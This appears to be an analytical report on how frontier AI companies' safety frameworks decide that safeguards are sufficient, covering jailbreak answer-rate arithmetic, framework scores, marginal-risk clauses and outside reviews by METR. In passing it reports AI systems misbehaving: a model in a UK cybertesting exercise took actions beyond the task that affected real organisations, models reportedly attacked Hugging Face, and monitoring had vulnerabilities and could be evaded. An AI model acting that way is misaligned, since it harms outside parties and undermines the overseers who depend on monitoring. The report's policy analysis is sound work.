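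xAI's framework still contained both limits in April 2026, when the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reported that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even under attack. This is encouraging, but the result comes from xAI's general set of harmful queries, and a model could do well on those and worse on specialist questions about viruses.

Neither number appears in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June. xAI now promises to proceed only if a model's risks "are determined to be acceptable". The framework mentions risk tiers and safety margins without specifying either, and bases the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". However, the new version covers development as well as deployment, adds harmful manipulation, and requires xAI to consider the overall risk as well as each separate risk. Its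 vocabulary comes largely from the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. xAI could have kept the old limits as a minimum within this broader process, and had planned to add more.

This was the second time xAI had removed numbers. SaferAI reports that a draft of the August 2025 framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. Between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds.

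| Company and version | Operative words | Kind of criterion | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, version 2 (2026) | "reduce risk to that of a moderate or lower model" | Required outcome | How much help is "substantial" |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Risk at "low or medium", and benefits that "outweigh any residual risk" | Required outcome, plus a weighing of benefits | How to weigh them, and any rule for loss of control |
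| Amazon, as counted in December 2025 | "appropriate safeguards in place" | Required controls, mostly unspecified for misuse | What makes a safeguard appropriate |
| NVIDIA, as counted in December 2025 | "likelihood x severity x observability" | Risk score | How the score relates to real scenarios |
| xAI, August and December 2025 | "less than 1 out of 20" and "less than 1 out of 2" | Measured test scores | How much harm a passing model could do |
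| xAI, June 2026 | "determined to be acceptable" | The company's own judgment | The acceptable level |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, June 2026 | No published framework | None | Everything |

### What a 5% answer rate allows

A model can pass xAI's test, which requires an answer rate below 5% on restricted requests, and still be likely to answer at least once if an attacker tries 20 times. Suppose the model answers each request with a probability of 4.9%, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it refuses all 20 is 0.951^20, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

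One answer is rarely enough to build a weapon. Suppose the attacker needs ten different answers and tries 20 times for each. The chance of getting all ten is 0.64 to the tenth power, or about 1%. Arithmetic like this underlies the hope that attackers will fail at long, difficult projects even if the model sometimes answers a single request. But with 60 tries for each answer, the chance rises to about 62%. That takes 600 requests, which a script can easily send. Whether the attacker succeeds then depends less on the answer rate than on whether the company notices the requests and closes the account, which xAI's limit didn't measure.

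Real attempts aren't independent, and this can help or hurt. The model might always refuse 95% of the questions and always answer the other 5%. Repeating a refused question would then be useless, but anyone could get the other answers on the first try, and these might include the step the whole project depends on. With a jailbreak, most wordings fail until someone finds one that works, and after that the answer rate for everyone who knows about it may be close to 100%.

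The size of the test also matters. A model that answered 4 of 100 restricted questions would pass at 4%, but by standard statistical methods its true rate on similar questions could plausibly be almost 10%. To keep the chance of the model answering at least once in 20 independent attempts below 5%, a company would need a rate of about 1 in 390 per attempt, and a much larger test to demonstrate it.

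None of these figures measures the probability of harm. Calculating that would also require estimates of how many people try, how often the answers are correct, and how many of those people could do the laboratory work. xAI applied the same limit to weak and capable models, although an answer rate of 5% could mean a negligible risk for a weak model and an intolerable one for a model that can explain how to make something new.

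Even so, the old rule was better than its replacement because a critic could argue for a stricter number and ask xAI for its results.

### How outsiders score the frameworks

SaferAI has made the most detailed attempt to grade these documents. It scored the twelve published frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which it derived from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. Two researchers divided the initial scoring between them, and two more checked it for consistency. They scored discretionary wording such as "we may consider" lower than firm promises. They did not consider anything outside the frameworks, such as model cards and research papers.

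The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators but leaves the grading to its own panel of seven experts. The panel members also see other evidence, including companies' survey answers, and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts. The table shows both sets of results, along with the institute's grades for "current harms", which reflect models' performance on safety tests and companies' records of incidents.

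| Company | SaferAI, overall | SaferAI, risk analysis | Future of Life Institute, frameworks | Future of Life Institute, current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | C- | D- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | Not graded | Not graded |
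| xAI | 16% | 21% | D | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Z.ai | Not scored | Not scored | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | Not scored | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | Not scored | F | D- |
| Mistral | Not scored | Not scored | F | F |

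The median overall score SaferAI gives companies is 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot without inventing anything. Copying would help least in risk analysis, where the ceiling is 39%. These criteria cover how much risk a company will tolerate and how good its safeguards must be, so they come closest to measuring whether a framework says when a risk is adequately resolved.

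Companies scored poorly on risk tolerance. None stated its tolerance as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. Meta scored highest for setting a tolerance at all, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. All three described outcomes they wanted to avoid, which for xAI meant more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But a tolerance must also state how unlikely those outcomes have to be. SaferAI also found that no company documented how it chose its tolerance, and almost none sought outside or public views on it.

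Companies scored much higher for safeguard thresholds stated in words than for numerical ones. OpenAI scored 75% for its verbal thresholds for misuse safeguards because it separates robustness, monitoring and trusted access. Anthropic scored 50% and Meta 10%. On security, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90% for tying detailed protections to capability levels, while OpenAI scored 10%. No company scored above 10% for numerical thresholds for misuse safeguards, and none showed in advance that meeting its thresholds would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance.

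SaferAI found that no company specified a measurable limit such as a maximum jailbreak success rate. This seems to conflict with xAI's 1-in-20 rule, which was in the framework by August 2025. The raters may have treated the rule as a measure of the model and not of its safeguards, or thought that "restricted queries" was too loosely defined to count. The rule is the closest thing to a numerical pass mark in any of the twelve frameworks, but SaferAI gave xAI very little credit on the criterion where it seems to belong.

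Many of the scores are for frameworks that companies have since replaced. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's policy before the February 2026 rewrite, and Meta, Google and xAI have also published new versions. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the figures above are best read as describing the frameworks around the end of 2025. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third.

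### Where the scorers disagree

SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, a lead that means very little on such a subjective scale. The Future of Life Institute's panel put Google ahead, as did AI Lab Watch, which gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI explains that it gave credit for explicit commitments in the framework, and that Meta had described its threat scenarios and monitoring in more detail, while Google had relied on phrases like "if deemed necessary". The other two also considered what companies do, such as the research they publish.

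SaferAI gave OpenAI's qualitative standards for misuse safeguards the highest mark of any company, while AI Lab Watch criticized the same standards as vague. Both verdicts are reasonable. If a scoring system has separate criteria for words and numbers, OpenAI can score well for naming its aims and poorly for not quantifying them, but the overall score doesn't show the difference.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticized xAI especially harshly. They found no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a deployment decision, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They were reviewing the older framework, which still had the numbers xAI later removed. They also complained that thresholds across the industry are rarely quantitative, which gives the public little chance to examine what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards.

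### Does a high score mean safer conduct?

Other companies don't reliably set a clearer bar. SaferAI says it checks whether a framework contains a commitment, but can't tell whether the commitment is good or whether the company keeps it. A company could earn a high mark for setting capability thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model in time. Another might take great care in private but lose marks for writing little down.

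xAI illustrates the gap between promise and practice. Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the company had released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that is standard in the industry. SaferAI cites the release as a broken commitment, since xAI had promised in its framework to share test results. The model card appeared in August. A better framework score wouldn't have detected the problem, because the promise itself was fine.

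The best score also doesn't guarantee that a company knows whether its own safeguards are working. Anthropic came first in both assessments, but it didn't notice that classifiers were missing from its contractors' conversations. For most of that time, the policy that SaferAI rated highest was in force.

The Future of Life Institute's grades allow a rough comparison across companies. Anthropic leads on both frameworks and current harms, which suggests some connection. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have no framework, earned a C- for current harms, above Meta's D- and xAI's F. The current harms grades are weak evidence about catastrophic risk, because they cover privacy, watermarks and harm to children as well as resistance to misuse. Meta's grade, for instance, reflects a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, which is unrelated to its rules on biological weapons.

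The institute's grades for risk assessment, which cover the tests companies have carried out, follow the framework grades more closely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+, Meta a D+, xAI a D-, and the four companies without frameworks an F. Writing a framework may push a company to test its models, or companies that already test their models may be more willing to write one. The grades are consistent with both explanations, and the institute mostly has to trust the companies' accounts of their own tests.

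## Can a company accept more risk because other models are already dangerous?

All three leading frameworks allow this, but on quite different terms. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival has a comparable model with weaker safeguards, but only on three conditions. Google DeepMind may count other companies' models in its favor whenever it judges a misuse risk. Anthropic must publish extra analysis and, in some cases, get extra approval.

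These rules depend on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic described absolute risk as the risk the world would face if every AI developer had models and practices like its own, so a worse competitor doesn't make a company's absolute risk any lower.

At least six of thirteen published frameworks allowed for some comparison with competitors' models, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a London research nonprofit.

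### What each clause requires

In version 2 of its framework, dated April 2025, OpenAI says it must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own requirements for that kind of capability, but only if it:

- finds that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
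- publicly acknowledges the change
- stays more protective than the other developer, and shares information to support that claim

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also weighs the baseline risk from other companies' models, as one of four factors, every time it judges safeguards. None of the three conditions applies to that judgment, so the group could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because rival models are already dangerous, and OpenAI wouldn't have to announce it.

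Version 3.1 of Google's framework, dated 17 April 2026, lets the company consider other models when it judges its own risk. For example, Google describes the marginal risk of a release as "likely low" when similarly capable public models have few safeguards. It can also judge the protection of its model weights adequate because it matches that of similar models, even for a model that automates AI research. The framework doesn't require Google to confirm how well protected the other models are, to disclose that it relied on the comparison, or to keep its own protections stronger than theirs.

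Anthropic's rule mostly requires disclosure. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, covers cases where the company finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, but justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk its own systems add. The company must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits come from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays "a major role" in the decision, the Risk Report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

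None of this limits how much risk Anthropic may accept. The disclosure duties also apply only if Anthropic itself finds that the industry-wide risk is high. If it rates the risk as low, it doesn't have to provide extra analysis, even if the rating is poorly supported, as METR found the February verdict on automated research to be.

A rival's release doesn't necessarily change whether a model meets a capability threshold. OpenAI measures how much a model helps with known biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures how much it helps with novel ones relative to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a model that meets the threshold still meets it after competitors catch up. The comparison with competitors affects what the company does once a model has met the threshold.

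### Anthropic's promises about competitors

Anthropic's old promise to keep risks "below acceptable levels" had exceptions. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it could lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that this "escape clause" was in a footnote and made all the company's commitments conditional in principle.

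Before the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if others lagged. For future, more dangerous models, it now starts with weaker requirements and raises them if it has a clear lead or its competitors are careful too. Its two promises to delay follow this pattern, and they cover only models that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

Those promises don't cover what may be the most likely situation, where several companies have such models and one of them is careless. Anthropic would have no clear lead, and not every competitor would have strong safeguards, so neither promise would apply. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases but doesn't commit to it. It also concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether one of these situations has arisen.

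Version 3.4 contains a third commitment. If strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost, the company will make a significant effort to do so, though it won't necessarily delay anything. This is modest but useful, because it can apply even if only one competitor has a better safeguard. Williams and Freund think it could support a "race to the top" and want other companies to copy it.

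### The argument for a marginal standard

Suppose anyone can download a model that gives competent help with a known pathogen. If a second company makes its chatbot refuse the same questions, an attacker can use the downloadable model instead. The refusals barely change the likelihood of an attack, but they still hinder vaccine researchers. Withholding the second model altogether would also prevent little harm, and people would lose even more of its benefits.

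This argument is strongest when the other model's weights are public, because nobody can recall the copies. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Risks from downloaded weights fit that description well, but risks from a rival's hosted chatbot don't, because the rival could still add a filter.

Marginal risk is also easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so an estimate of absolute risk is mostly guesswork, but testers can compare two models to see which gives more help. Another argument, which Anthropic used to justify its rewrite, is that a careful developer who holds back may let a careless one take the lead. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra while Anthropic kept a new model, "Model 2", for internal use. An analyst quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising,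 no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) predicted that if Anthropic alone didn't pause internally, it would probably be first to reach AGI, or human-level general AI. That is one commentator's guess, but predictions like it make companies reluctant to stop alone.

For misuse, the substitution argument works only if attackers know about the more dangerous model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. Someone who wouldn't find an obscure model, or couldn't run it, might still use a famous chatbot whose safeguards had been lowered.

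The argument is weakest for loss of control, because there may be no attacker who could switch to another model. If one poorly controlled AI system has a 1% chance of escaping, adding a second raises the chance of at least one escape to almost 2%, assuming the two are independent. Google is therefore right to ignore competitors' models when it judges deployment safeguards for automated research. OpenAI's clause covers self-improvement as well as weapons and hacking, but its condition about overall risk should make the clause very hard to use for self-improvement.

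### Illustration: five small additions

Suppose five companies each release a model that adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each company compares its model with the world as it stands and decides the added risk is small enough to accept. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the models causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.998^5, or about 1% a year. Over ten years it is about 9.5%, compared with about 2% for one model alone.

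Every company has described its own share correctly. A limit of 0.5 points per company would have stopped none of them, but a 0.5-point limit for the whole industry would have stopped the third. The moving baseline also makes later additions look smaller, because the second company doubles the existing risk from AI while the fifth increases it by only a quarter.

The result is different if the models are interchangeable, so that the same attackers could use any of them and need only one.

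| | Separate risks | Interchangeable models |
|---|---|---|
| Added by the first company | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Added by each later company | 0.2 points | Nothing |
| Total | About 1 point | 0.2 points |
| Prevented if one company withdraws its model | About 0.2 points | Nothing |
| Prevented if all five withdraw | About 1 point | 0.2 points |

Real models probably fall somewhere between the two columns. With separate risks, the danger is that small additions accumulate. Interchangeable models look more reassuring, but each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would prevent nothing, because the other four would still be available. All five can say this, although together they are responsible for the entire risk.

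Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have developed cancer anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable, even though precautions at any one mine would not have prevented the cancer.

Under Meta's first framework, from February 2025, a model met the critical capability threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies had released equally dangerous models, neither would have met that test.

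Comparison with existing systems can instead set a minimum standard for safety. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

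### How would a company know that a rival is worse?

A company that wants to lower its safeguards because another model is already dangerous must show that the other model is as capable as its own, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them wouldn't meaningfully increase the total risk.

It is difficult to determine how dangerous another company's model is. Anthropic couldn't establish whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a biology threshold, even with full access to it. A company assessing a competitor's model would often have to rely on published test scores, which may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. Joint testing could help, and companies have occasionally done it.

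Safeguards are even harder to compare from outside, partly because companies keep the details secret from attackers. Anthropic itself took months to notice the missing classifiers on its contractor platforms, which about 50,000 people could use, according to The Next Web. So a rival would have had little chance of assessing its protection correctly. Companies also have a motive to overrate their own safeguards and underrate a competitor's, because doing so would save them money.

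### How well the clauses meet the objections

| Objection | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 | Anthropic, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small additions accumulate | Partly met: the change must not "meaningfully" increase overall risk, but the word has no number | Not met | Partly met: Anthropic must acknowledge significant absolute risk, but sets no limit |
| Each company can cite the others | Partly met: OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival | Not met: matching similar models can be enough for security | Partly met: Anthropic must publish its reasoning and may need extra approval |
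| Equivalence is hard to establish | Partly met: OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" the facts, but gives no method | Not met | Partly met: Anthropic must publish what it knows about competitors, but sets no standard of proof |

OpenAI's formal clause is the best because its conditions restrict the decision itself as well as what the company publishes about it. The requirement to stay more protective would keep two companies with the same rule from undercutting each other in turn. But it allows a large drop if the rival's safeguards are weak enough. If OpenAI blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocked 50%, OpenAI could fall to 51% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this. The quiet route through the Safety Advisory Group has none of these protections.

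Anthropic is better on candor because it promises to admit when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its marginal contribution is limited. Williams and Freund argue that the old escape clause gave the company an incentive to claim that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. The new policy reduces that incentive for future models because Anthropic no longer has to make that claim to proceed. But it also leaves Anthropic freer to accept a high risk openly.

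### Has any company used its clause?

As of early December 2026, no company was publicly known to have invoked one of these clauses. For OpenAI, this is fairly good evidence that it hasn't used the formal clause, because that clause requires a public acknowledgement. In August 2026, when OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, it tightened its security requirements.

Anthropic hasn't needed its clause. In February it based its decision to continue on a finding that all four risks it assessed were low, and its August ratings were no higher than "low". Google could rely on a competitor's weak safeguards without telling anyone, so the lack of a public case is very weak evidence that it hasn't.

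Comparisons with rivals can also affect a decision without counting as marginal risk analysis. Anthropic's August report justifies its work at the frontier partly by the benefits of having a responsible company there. Mowshowitz saw some merit in this argument but summed it up as "You should see the other guy." Anthropic's special approval rule covers comparisons of risk, so it wouldn't apply to a case based on those benefits.

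## Who decides that safeguards are enough, and does anyone outside check?

A senior executive usually makes the final judgment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta assign it to one or two specific positions, while Google DeepMind doesn't say in its framework who decides. Outsiders examine some of these judgments, and METR has repeatedly found weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence. But none of the four frameworks gives an outside reviewer the power to block a release.

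### Decision rights at four companies

| Role | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | Meta, version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares the evidence | Staff, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Not named | Staff from several disciplines, led by the Director of Alignment and Risk |
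| Recommends | Safety Advisory Group | No single body, though staff give written feedback | Not named | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed |
| Decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate governance function" | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk |
| Can overrule | The board | Nobody named, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Not named | Nobody named, though the board has general oversight |
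| Outsiders consulted | Testers and experts, if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it | Usually trusted experts, and formal reviewers in some cases | Testers, in the case of Gemini 4 Argon | Experts, where Meta thinks it appropriate |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group depends heavily on the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair, and can renew the members' one-year terms. The chief executive or a delegate accepts any residual risk and can decide without the group, so that it can't "filibuster" a release. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, which is the clearest power to overrule at any of the four companies. But directors reversing a decision would have to apply the same undefined standard, "sufficiently minimize", so they would mostly be replacing the chief executive's judgment with their own.

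At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how it should affect development and deployment. They then send their decision, the Risk Report and the internal feedback on it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer also decides how to interpret the policy where judgment is needed, so one of the two people applying the standard has a large say in what it means. The trust can request an outside review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers.

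Meta combines the roles even more closely. Its Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the risk assessment and, according to one passage, can also approve the model for deployment. Another passage requires approval from the Chief AI Officer, who supervises the director. If that passage governs, a superior at least looks at the director's work before release.

Google's phrase, "appropriate governance function," is less specific and could mean a committee with no stake in the product or the managers who want to launch it.

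Employees provide another check. Anthropic promises to share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report breaches anonymously, and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's staff can request a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. These arrangements make it harder to hide a bad decision, but they don't give anyone below the top leadership the power to change it.

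### Why it matters who decides

Astra had a 91.5% refusal rate on OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks. That would pass a rule requiring at least 90% and fail one requiring at least 95%, whoever applied the rule. Under "sufficiently minimize", OpenAI's chief executive and a critic of the company could both apply the rule honestly to that result and reach opposite verdicts. A vague criterion therefore makes it much more important who decides, because that person also sets the standard.

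There are still good reasons to choose an executive. A safety committee can recommend a pause, but only someone in charge of the whole company can move staff and computing power from a product to its safeguards, or turn down the revenue. It is also easier to hold one named person responsible than a committee whose members can each say they had doubts.

Commercial pressure may bias executives' decisions about whether safeguards are enough. If they delay a release, the company immediately loses customers and revenue, whereas most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. When the evidence is mixed and the standard is vague, even an executive acting in good faith who badly wants to proceed will tend to find the favorable reading more convincing. OpenAI's instruction to keep further safety demands as "non-disruptive as possible" pushes the group that advises its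 executives in the same direction.

Executives do sometimes accept the commercial cost of safety. In October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered criticism from the safety advocate Nathan Calvin by listing choices that he said had been commercially expensive, including supporting California's AI safety law, filtering biology questions aggressively and delaying the Mythos model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that these choices had cost Anthropic a lot, but thought other legitimate considerations had compelled several of them. Calvin's complaints included the February rewrite that dropped Anthropic's promise to pause. Amodei defended the rewrite as necessary for flexibility. A good record is a reason to trust a particular executive, but whoever holds the job next will inherit the same decision rights.

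### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

The people who prepare the evidence also matter, because a chief executive can only weigh the risks that somebody has described. In August 2026, a dispute arose over who was preparing that evidence at OpenAI.

On 17 August, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biology and for hacking. Nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI had described the change, which came weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

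OpenAI denied this the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. Constantin's article now includes an admission that the outlet should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

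The two accounts conflict over whether the team still exists, but both describe specialists who each lead work on one kind of risk. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework doesn't assign any decisions to a preparedness team, so the formal powers of the Safety Advisory Group, the chief executive and the board stayed the same either way.

People's ability to spot risks that cross subjects may have changed. OpenAI warns in the framework that a model good enough at hacking to evade monitoring could compromise OpenAI's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". The safeguards against biological misuse might then depend on a finding by the cybersecurity specialists. Either a single head of safety or the advisory group could make that connection, but only by looking for it. The question was urgent because in the same weeks OpenAI was assembling the evidence it would use to declare Astra's safeguards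 sufficient.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment case

The most detailed outside judgments concern Anthropic. On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It covered the August report's eight-claim argument that the risk from misaligned models was low.

METR worked only from the internal version of the report and called its own review "relatively lightweight". The reviewers could assess Anthropic's reasoning and saw examples withheld from the public, but they relied on the company's account of its tests and monitoring. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor edits after hearing Anthropic's comments but changed none of its conclusions.

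METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk in mid-July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Passing a test is only weak evidence that a model is safe if a more dangerous model would also pass.

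After seeing the withheld examples, METR's reviewers were more worried about the safeguards and thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have had too favorable a view of the monitoring, which was one of the main protections.

METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion while doubting so much of the support for it partly because of how the argument is structured. If Anthropic's first claim is right, its models lack strong covert capabilities, so a misaligned model would probably fail at serious sabotage even if the other protections were poor. Later claims depend on training, alignment tests and monitoring, and Anthropic is fairly cautious about some of these claims. It thinks catastrophic harm from a model with unknown, pervasive misalignment is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

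A finding based on limited capabilities, much like Google's rule for models below every threshold, can justify going ahead with the current model, but it doesn't establish that the safeguards would be enough for a stronger one. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow. METR's agreement also applied to models as they stood on 15 July, more than three months before the review came out. By then Anthropic had moved on to Claude Mythos 5.1.

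Anthropic also had its own model comment on the case, in a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment". The review might catch errors in the reasoning, but it is hardly independent when the question is whether Claude models are trustworthy.

### The right rating for the wrong reasons

METR (2026) had come to a similar conclusion in its 8 May review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February report. That section relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR found provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. More fundamentally, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research well before fully automating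 it.

If METR had relied only on Anthropic's evidence, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted the rating because of evidence that had emerged since Claude Opus 4.6 came out. METR's own tests indicated the model couldn't do the research, and nobody had publicly reported it automating a key field. That is a reasonable basis for a judgment in May, but Anthropic didn't have all of this evidence when it released the model.

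METR had much better access for the November review of automated research. It saw a private version of the August Risk Report and extensive other unpublished data, and again accepted that the risk had been low.

The improved access created a new difficulty. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since details of how to automate research could increase the risk. But readers have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, and METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. To limit the problem, METR published a table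 of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

### How independent is METR?

Anthropic had already expanded METR's access before the November reviews came out. On 15 October, it announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). It also gave them company computers and a place to work. Under this arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

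When Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank supervisor has the government's power behind it, while METR can stay only as long as Anthropic lets it. METR is also much smaller, with about 35 employees to Anthropic's thousands. It refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which can be worth a lot of money. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them.

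The objection about power seems right. The one about social ties is harder to assess. METR's reviews include criticism that must have been unwelcome at Anthropic, so the ties haven't kept METR quiet. They could still affect its judgment on close questions, and much of this evidence is open to interpretation. For formal external reviews, Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate there. The same rule covers the reviewers' managers. METR could answer part of the criticism by publishing, with each review, a statement that everyone involved meets those conditions.

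### Who tests the safeguards themselves?

Most outside testing before a release concerns what a model can do. METR (2026), for example, made a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. The assessment could help establish whether the model had crossed a capability threshold, but not whether the safeguards would hold if it had.

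Government testers often have the same focus, and they may need to disable safeguards to test hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards disabled and internet access deliberately enabled. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organizations. This is important evidence about the model's alignment, but it can't show whether the disabled safeguards would have stopped a malicious user. The institute's work on Astra's ability to evade monitoring came closer to testing whether safeguards work.

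A more direct test took place at OpenAI. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reported on 23 October that METR had stress-tested the company's internal monitoring in a pilot exercise and found several new vulnerabilities. A judgment that safeguards are sufficient most needs this kind of outside evidence, because the testers tried to defeat the safeguard. The article appeared about seven weeks after OpenAI had declared Astra's safeguards sufficient.

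Google and Meta have also accepted some outside scrutiny. Both took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies were using internally. The assessment covered one month and did not review whether a particular release had adequate safeguards.

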